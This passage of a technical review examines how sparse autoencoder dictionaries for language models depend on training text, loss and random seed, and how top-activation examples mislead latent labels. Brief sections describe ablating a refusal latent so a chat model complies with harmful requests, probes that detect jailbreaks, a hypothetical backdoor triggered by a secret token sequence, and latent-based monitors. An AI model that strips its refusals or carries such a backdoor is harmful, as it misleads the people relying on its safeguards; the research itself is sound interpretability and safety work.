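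Muhamed and colleagues then used specialised dictionaries to repair a biased classifier. It had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed latents that carried information about gender and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives its accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession it handled worst.

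| Dictionaries | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of the size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialised data helped most when the dictionary was small. At full size, retraining the classifier almost eliminated the advantage.

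Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. If Lᵢ is the usual loss on token i, and t is a number that the researcher chooses, the tilted loss is

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(t·Lᵢ))

For four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 when t is 1 and about 4.9 when t is 10, so a large t makes training focus on the worst token. In a test with a very small language model and only 64 latents, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. Muhamed and colleagues describe this method as giving up some precise control over concepts to cover more of them. It also takes more computation and can make training unstable. Training may also focus on tokens that are hard to reconstruct for reasons other than rarity, since some tokens have large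 errors at every dictionary size.

The choice of example texts also biases the results. Keyword search worked noticeably worse on physics instructions than on physics papers, and repeated training on the examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on the instructions. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for before they can collect examples, so this method is better at filling known gaps than at finding new ones.

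In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models entirely on medical text, using about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens. On this text, their dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents. A linear map could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests that fewer features were missing. One of their latents responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope latents they list included ones for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

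O'Neill and colleagues conclude that domain-specific SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but their evidence falls well short of showing this. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, so the domain was closer to exam questions than to medicine. They tested how well they could describe the latents on the same collection, nearly all of which they had already used for training. A score on new medical text from another source would be much stronger evidence. Their largest dictionary had about a million latents but only 47 training tokens per latent, compared with the 1,200 unique activations per latent that Koriagin and colleagues found necessary on general text, though a narrow domain may need fewer. O'Neill and colleagues also report no scores on non-medical text, so we don't know how much specializing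 in medicine hurt performance elsewhere.

### Web text and chat

One experiment measured the losses in both directions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile, which they treat as web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, and both datasets used the chat model's usual formatting.

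| Training text | Test text | Active per token | Variance explained | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

On web text, the chat dictionary explained about six percentage points less variance than the web dictionary, despite using more latents. The web dictionary had a similar shortfall on chat text, also while using more latents. The model's loss rose more than twice as much with the chat dictionary as with the web dictionary on web text, but on chat text it rose about 29% more with the web dictionary than with the chat dictionary.

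The dictionaries differed more in how they represented refusal than these averages suggest. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues calculated it as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the web dictionary to reconstruct this direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary did. Two of the chat dictionary's top three latents for the direction activated at the end of harmful requests, while one of the web dictionary's top three activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

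Removing the direction of the best chat latent from the model made it comply with harmful requests slightly more often than removing the refusal direction. The closest web latent worked less well and seemed to respond to mentions of harm more generally. We would expect this if dictionaries mostly learn latents for common concepts, since web text discusses bombs more often than it asks how to build one. The web dictionary still partly captured the refusal direction, but anyone searching it for a refusal latent would probably have missed that direction.

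Kissane and colleagues found that the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model (before chat training) with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with web text. But they studied one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text.

A larger dictionary might also help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained a dictionary on the GPT-4o base model, using documents like those in its pre-training data. It then applied the dictionary to chats with later versions of the model and found latents that control whether narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour. This dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the one that mostly missed refusal. Concepts related to misbehaviour may also be more common in the training data than refusal, because ordinary documents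 contain many unpleasant characters but few chatbots refusing requests.

Adding extra text on a chosen subject to the training data is less drastic than training on one domain. Kissane and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons in 2024 and got more latents related to them. Narrowing the data too far could also cause problems. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations of those concepts.

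### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Latents may fail on new kinds of input even when their training text matches the intended use. One way to check is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations or latents, and test it on unfamiliar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) did this on eight datasets, using test examples with changes such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes trained on the original activations performed better on these examples than probes trained on SAE latents.

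*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the same problem in a safety task. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Probes on the original activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

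The model therefore had information about harmful intent that carried over to new jailbreaks, but the SAE latents did not isolate it well. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped only partly, so their training text was probably not the sole cause. Ordinary probes succeeded, but training them requires labelled examples of the concept, so they cannot replace a dictionary when researchers don't know what to look for.

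The wording of a prompt affects which latents respond. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 27 published SAEs on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 3, transforming the prompts while keeping a target piece of text intact. The paper selected latents that changed under these transformations and tested them on new variants, where they moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets of similar latents. Because these changes are systematic, collecting more examples with the same wording would not average them out, so researchers need examples with varied wording to learn what a latent responds to.

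An SAE's poor fit to an input can also serve as a warning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAEs to rank inputs by how far they shift a model's activations from familiar ones. It reports that even typos can cause such shifts and make reasoning worse, and that successful jailbreaks exploit unfamiliar regions of the activation space. This approach depends on the SAE's overall fit, so individual latents need not be meaningful. But an input can differ from the SAE's training data without differing from the model's. For example, an SAE trained on web text may fit an ordinary chat poorly even though the model was trained on millions of chats.

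### Behaviour that no sampled prompt elicits

Some behaviour may never appear in a sample, however large the sample is. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only after a secret sequence of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible sequences of that length, so random prompts would almost certainly never include the right one. A latent for the sequence would look dead, and an SAE trained on ordinary text would probably not have one. The bound of 3/n would still be correct for ordinary text, but it doesn't limit how often someone who knows the sequence will use it.

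The dictionary might still contain a latent for the misbehaviour itself. If the secret sequence makes the model write insecure code, for example, a latent for insecure code could exist because such code appears in ordinary text. That latent would help a researcher recognise the behaviour once it occurred, but its inactivity beforehand would not rule the behaviour out.

A very low rate can also matter in practice. If a latent activates on one token in 100 million, it will activate about 10,000 times when people run a trillion tokens through the model. A sample of 10 million tokens would probably contain no activations.

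Sampling can't prove that a neuron will never activate, but examining its weights sometimes can. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes the score w · x + b, and an earlier normalisation step keeps the length of x below R. The score can then never exceed R‖w‖ + b. If that bound is negative, the neuron cannot activate on any input. If it is positive, some vector would activate the neuron, but no text may produce that vector. This test could distinguish some neurons that can never activate from those that rarely do, but it would leave many cases undecided.

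A unit's silence is much more informative about a single run than about what the unit does on other inputs. If a ReLU neuron is at zero on some token, it contributes nothing to the layer's output there. But a silent latent does not show that the concept a researcher has attached to it is absent. If a latent labelled "deception" is silent while a model answers a question, the model might still represent deception through other latents, in another layer, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

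## What the training objective and the random seed select

Training can also cause a latent to fail to activate when its concept is present. An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and a dictionary can often lower that loss by departing from the features it is supposed to find. Where several dictionaries reach nearly the same loss, the random seed determines which one training produces. More text would not remove either problem, so a dictionary is not a neutral sample of the model's features.

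### Splitting a concept

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a concept among several latents. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, San Francisco had one latent in a smaller dictionary and eleven in a larger one. Splitting lowers the loss when a concept comes in several varieties that don't occur together.

Suppose a model represents every mathematical input along one direction at strength 1, and adds a second direction at strength 0.5, which is different for algebra and geometry. All three directions are perpendicular, and half of the inputs concern each topic. The best single latent points at the average of the algebra and geometry inputs and leaves a squared error of 0.125. Two latents, one for mathematics-plus-algebra and one for mathematics-plus-geometry, leave no error. Three latents, for mathematics, algebra and geometry, also leave none, but their activations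 add up to 1.5 on every input, compared with about 1.12 for the pair. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the pair over the three, and no latent represents mathematics as a whole.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, with one latent responding to tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe for each letter on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a further split whenever the extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. Dictionaries with fewer active latents split letters more often.

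Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because a person can easily recognise both halves of the letter L. But it means the number of latents can overstate the number of concepts.

### Absorbing a general concept

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent survives, but it stops responding to some of the cases it should cover.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t a perpendicular direction for the word "short", both of length one and present at strength 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation is s for "sun" and s + t for "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

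| Word | Activation | Latents s and t | Penalty | Latents s and (s + t)/√2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | s | 1, 0 | λ | 1, 0 | λ |
| "short" | s + t | 1, 1 | 2λ | 0, 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss. Its "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, so the "starts with S" latent can stay at zero on "short". A standard encoder can produce these values by computing the scores (s − t) · x and √2 t · x. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

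Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding to inputs that contained both, while the latents for the other two features remained correct.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the S direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero damaged the model's answer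 far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the S direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a token always determines its own first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same first-letter tests, so it is less clear how often absorption affects other kinds of concept.

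A test of concept recall could easily miss the problem, because the dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" and the passages that activate it look right. The gaps appear only when someone checks the latent on words that should activate it.

### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. If there are too few, the reconstruction error causes a different distortion, in which one latent points mainly at one feature but mixes in some of another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this distortion hedging.

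For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features and only one latent. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the latent points exactly at the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the inputs with both features. We can find the best direction from the averages of the products of the two features' strengths, which form the matrix

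(0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1)

Its leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.30), so the best latent includes almost a third as much of the second feature as of the first. With this latent, the error rises from 0 to 0.08 on inputs with only the first feature but falls from 1 to 0.45 on inputs with both, and the average error falls to 0.07.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on similar data. When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of the inputs that contained it, the latent included about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. The calculation above gives 0.24. When the second feature was less likely if the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in either case, although it could help when the features were positively correlated and each also occurred alone.

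Nobody knows the correct directions in a real model, so one test for hedging adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training with and without them. It then measures how much the old latents differ between the two versions along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. If the old latents had mixed in parts of missing features, those parts should disappear once the features have their own latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

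Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two training runs that drift apart for unrelated reasons will probably differ most along the high-variance ones. In a more concrete example, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of its direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

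Hedging gets worse as dictionaries shrink, while absorption gets worse as they grow. No choice of size avoids both.

### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers usually treat the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a free choice, with fewer giving a simpler description and more giving a better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that there is a correct number, and that an SAE learns wrong latents if it uses any other.

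One experiment used data generated from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, with random correlations between them. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. Many latents were still correct with 18 active, but with five, every latent was a mixture of features. The mixtures followed the correlations, so in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely appear together.

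These mixtures lower the loss. With five latents active, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features. Five correct directions can represent only five of the roughly 11 features present, but a mixture also represents part of the features that usually occur with its main one. In a smaller example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features with slightly too few active latents, and the SAE moved away from them. They also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss when too few latents are active.

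This undermines the common practice of ranking SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. If that number is too low, the ranking would put a mixed dictionary above a perfect one.

To find the right number of active latents, they propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which was lowest at the correct number in their artificial data. They report that in Gemma 2 2B, the number with the lowest similarity coincides with the best results for probes on a few latents, and that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. This agreement is useful evidence, but it does not show that Gemma has a single correct number, because different tokens may need very different numbers of features.

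### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The distortions described so far come from the data and the loss, so they would recur with any random seed. The seed adds further differences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder pairings agreed, which is essentially the same strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues used. In TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in dictionaries with about 131,000 latents, trained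 on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run responded to short strings inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the first latent. Sharing fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

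On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries shared more latents across runs than TopK dictionaries did, even when a similar number of latents were active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs using 16,384 latents at one layer of GPT-2. They looked for each latent's decoder direction in many other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7. The last two columns give the shares of latents that recurred in at most 5% and in at least 95% of those runs.

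| Design | Active per token | Variance explained | Recur in ≤ 5% of runs | Recur in ≥ 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At a similar number of active latents, ReLU is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. ReLU can explain about as much variance as TopK with 32 active latents and still be more stable, but it needs almost three times as many active latents to do so. One likely cause of its stability is the penalty on large activations, which TopK lacks. In GPT-2, such a penalty greatly reduced the disagreement that massive activations cause.

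A dictionary can be stable across seeds and still be incorrect, because hedging and the mixing that occurs when too few latents are active both follow correlations in the data. Separate runs will therefore tend to learn the same mixtures. The table also shows a conflict with the advice in "Sparse but Wrong". Raising the number of active TopK latents may separate mixed features, but it makes the dictionary depend more on the seed.

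### What the unstable latents contain

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs for their main experiment. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents (those in at most 5% of runs), but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones.

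This makes the low overlap less worrying if the main goal is to reconstruct activations. It is less reassuring about coverage, because a latent for a rare concept would also have a small average effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the runs often find the same subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) but different individual directions within it. Like the weekday circle, a subspace can have many equally good sets of latents. They tested this on artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred in almost every run, while those for the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs did find the plane.

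In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension, which discounts directions the latents barely use, of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (about 59% to 65%). Agreement on so many dimensions is a much weaker result than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports one mechanism but does not prove that it explains every unstable latent.

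*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar prediction from theory. Reordering or rescaling the latents leaves an SAE's output exactly the same, and some rotations of a group of latents that are active together may leave it approximately the same. The starting weights and the penalty should therefore affect agreement on single directions more than on subspaces.

### A capture-recapture illustration

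It is tempting to use the overlap between two runs to estimate how many features a model has. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m appear in both, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For Llama 3 8B, each run "caught" 131,072 latents, and 30% of these, or about 39,300, appeared in both. This gives

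N = 131,072 × 131,072 ÷ 39,322 ≈ 437,000

Each dictionary would then contain 30% of the model's features, and the two together would contain 51%. This calculation is only an illustration, and Paulo and Belrose do not make it. The table uses invented amounts to show how the answer would change if each assumption failed in a particular way.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Corrected number | The 437,000 is |
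|---|---|---|---|
| All features are equally easy to find | Every run finds the same 30,000 common features, and the rest are equally likely | 1.1 million | Too low |
| The runs are independent | Half of the features are too rare in the shared training data for either run to learn | 874,000 | Too low |
| Matching recognises a repeated feature | The runs really share 60%, but half of the shared features point in different directions | 218,000 | Too high |
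| Every latent is a feature | Each run has 30,000 artefacts with no match | 260,000 | Too high |
| Every match is a feature | Both runs learn the same 10,000 mixtures | 500,000 | Too low |

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that two runs shared 42% of their latents. If all features were equally easy to find and the runs were independent, a latent from one run would be missing from all eight others with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. The actual share was about 35%, so the simple model fits these results badly. Some of the latents found in only one run may represent features that are hard to find, which would make the estimate too low, while others may be artefacts, which would make it too high.

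The simple model also predicts a shared fraction of n ÷ N, which would double if the dictionary doubled in size. The measured fraction instead fell as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries seem to describe the activations in more varied ways rather than finding more of a fixed set of features. If the network has no canonical list of units, there is no true N, so the estimate of 437,000 is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

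### Random networks and random dictionaries

Training SAEs on a model with random weights is a way to check whether a dictionary's good scores depend on anything the model has learned. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and still obtained latents with plausible automatic descriptions. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so the SAE's latents can pick up patterns in the text itself.

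Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2. The automatic descriptions could again score highly on the random network, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful extra check, even though stable latents can be mixtures.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made parts of the SAE random. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost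 none, so the features could be recovered, but success depended heavily on the design.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, and learns only thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start.

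The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. On Gemma, it explained 79% of the variance with JumpReLU, compared with 85% for full training, and automatic descriptions of its latents scored 0.88 with BatchTopK, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well when the researchers edited latents to change one fact about a city while leaving others alone. The fully frozen versions did worse on the editing test and on reconstruction, where they explained 58% and 60% of the variance. But when a probe used a single latent to detect a concept, the frozen decoder sometimes did as well as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

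The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because each direction can turn 37 degrees from its start and still have a similarity of 0.8 to it. That turn is enough to give the direction a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its start. The decoder's good scores therefore show that the tests barely distinguish a dictionary that learns its directions freely from one that must stay near an arbitrary start, not that random directions are as good as learned ones. The share of latents that two seeds have in common should distinguish the two kinds of dictionary better, because two latents that started in perpendicular directions and both turned that far towards the same feature would have a similarity of only 0.36.

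Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluations, not SAEs as a whole, and acknowledge that their artificial features occur independently, unlike those in real networks. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) partly answer the recovery results in *Beyond SAEs*. In their artificial data, ordinary SAEs generally did well with small dictionaries and evenly common features, but badly with large dictionaries and uneven frequencies. Nobody knows which conditions best resemble those in a language model.

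Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. If latents stay close to their starting directions, some of these matches may reflect the shared seed more than the model.

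### Methods for less biased dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are mainly a response to absorption. They divide the dictionary into nested groups, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and the training loss adds up the errors of all the groups. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not, that group's error increases when the "starts with S" latent does not activate on the word "short".

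But the smallest groups are very small dictionaries, which makes hedging worse. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues, in *Feature Hedging*, therefore gave the smaller groups less weight to make the two effects partly cancel. In artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step towards the smallest group improved results on several tests, including those for splitting and for probes, and kept absorption fairly low. One weight per group can't balance every pair of features, so some hedging and absorption remain.

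To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained more stable latents. This method makes a dictionary easier to reproduce, but it may leave out rare concepts that only a few runs found. Keeping the whole pool might work better for finding missing concepts.

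Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, replaces the SAE's encoder with a search for the best combination of latents for each input, and uses this search throughout training. It then recalculates the activations of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. A separate penalty discourages very similar latents from being active together. In 16 artificial settings, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly.

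A test on real activations compared ConSDL with six SAE designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, in two language models and two image models. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for the similarity of matched directions between seeds and 0.78 for the correlation of matched latents' activations. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. Probes on a few latents worked about as well as before.

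The ablations show how a consistency score can mislead. For the image model CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar latents raised the similarity between seeds from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was included.

ConSDL is less clearly a remedy for absorption or hedging. Choi and colleagues chose their artificial features independently of one another, so their tests had no hierarchies or correlations. In the first-letter example, both dictionaries reconstruct the words perfectly, and the penalty on similar latents would not apply to the absorbing pair because the two are never active together. The search also requires more computation during training, and Choi and colleagues have tested ConSDL only on small models, with dictionaries of at most 12,288 latents. They do not establish that it would improve agreement between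 runs at the size of the Llama dictionaries, where two runs shared only 30% of their latents.

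## Which latents are examined and which examples name them

A dictionary contains far more latents than anyone can examine. At one minute each, the 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person working full time about a century. Researchers therefore rank the latents, for example by how strongly they respond to a prompt, and examine only those near the top. Rankings by importance can favour latents that another training run would not reproduce, as happened with GPT-2. For each chosen latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model labels what those texts have in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same practice for image models, where the labelling model receives the images with the highest activations, sometimes with the inactive regions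 masked.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A label such as "lighthouses" can fail in two ways. The latent may activate on text that has nothing to do with lighthouses, or it may stay silent on text that does. Anthropic's July 2024 updates define a measure for each:

specificity = probability that the concept is present, given that the latent is active

sensitivity = probability that the latent is active, given that the concept is present

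Machine learning researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and specificity "precision". The strongest examples can't be used to measure sensitivity, because the latent is active in all of them, and they show specificity only at the highest activations.

Suppose a latent activates on 10,000 tokens of a large sample. Of these, 800 come from text about lighthouses, with activations spread evenly between 4 and 10. The other 9,200 come from text about harbours, desk lamps, chess and many other subjects, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 20 strongest examples are all about lighthouses, so anyone labelling the latent from those examples would choose "lighthouses".

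| How the activations count | Share about lighthouses |
|---|---|
| Only the strongest 20 | 100% |
| All equally | 8% |
| In proportion to their strength | 55% |
| In proportion to their squared strength | 93% |

The last row reflects how much the latent adds to the reconstruction, because the squared length of its contribution equals its squared activation. By that measure the label is nearly right, but it is wrong for 92% of the tokens on which the latent is active.

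A wider selection of examples may not reveal the problem. If a researcher divides the range from 0 to 10 into ten equal intervals and shows examples from each, every interval above 1 contains only lighthouses or is empty. If she instead divides the activations into ten groups with the same number in each, nine of the groups contain no lighthouses.

Suppose the sample mentions lighthouses on 4,000 tokens. The latent activates on 800 of them, so its sensitivity is 20%. The other 3,200 never appear among the latent's examples, however many examples the researcher reads.

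### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The same question arises for a well-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues named it after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. To measure specificity, they took roughly 1,000 activations of this latent and of three others, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fitted each one, from 0 (irrelevant throughout the context) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). The strong activations fitted their labels very well, but specificity fell as the activations weakened.

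*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, objects that most of the bridge latent's activations are weak. Its author estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations, and that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge under the rubric.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or weak activations may mark related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The dictionary may also separate features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. If the commentary's interpretation of the graph is correct, related ideas can't be the main reason, because even vaguely related text scores at least 1 on the rubric.

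They also argue that weak activations matter less, because the strongest ones influence the model's behaviour most and rounding weak ones down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. A reply to the commentary similarly proposes weighting activations by their strength, as in the third row of the table, but notes that removing the weak ones still makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

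How much this matters depends on what the label is for. When Templeton and colleagues set the latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the label is a good predictor of what strong activation does. Such a label would be a poor basis for an alarm, as in the commentary's example of shutting down a model whenever a "code error" latent activates too much. Weak activations would cause false alarms, and a threshold high enough to prevent them would miss some real errors.

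### One neuron, several labels

The strongest examples also depend on which texts a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs came into use on language models. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early Google language model, and recorded one final-layer vector for each. The sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

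On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had searched only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples or random ones. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions in the activation space, where both found one in 82% of 33 sets.

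Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space and to the narrow range of sentences in each dataset. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction have something different in common in each dataset. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

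The neurons in this study were coordinates of the residual stream, which are no more special than other directions in it, so it makes sense that they did no better than random directions. SAE latents are inactive on most text, so a new collection of texts may fail to activate a latent rather than suggest a different meaning for it. But the result for random directions still applies to any label based on a few top examples, because a clear pattern among ten texts is weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

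### Two tests of sensitivity

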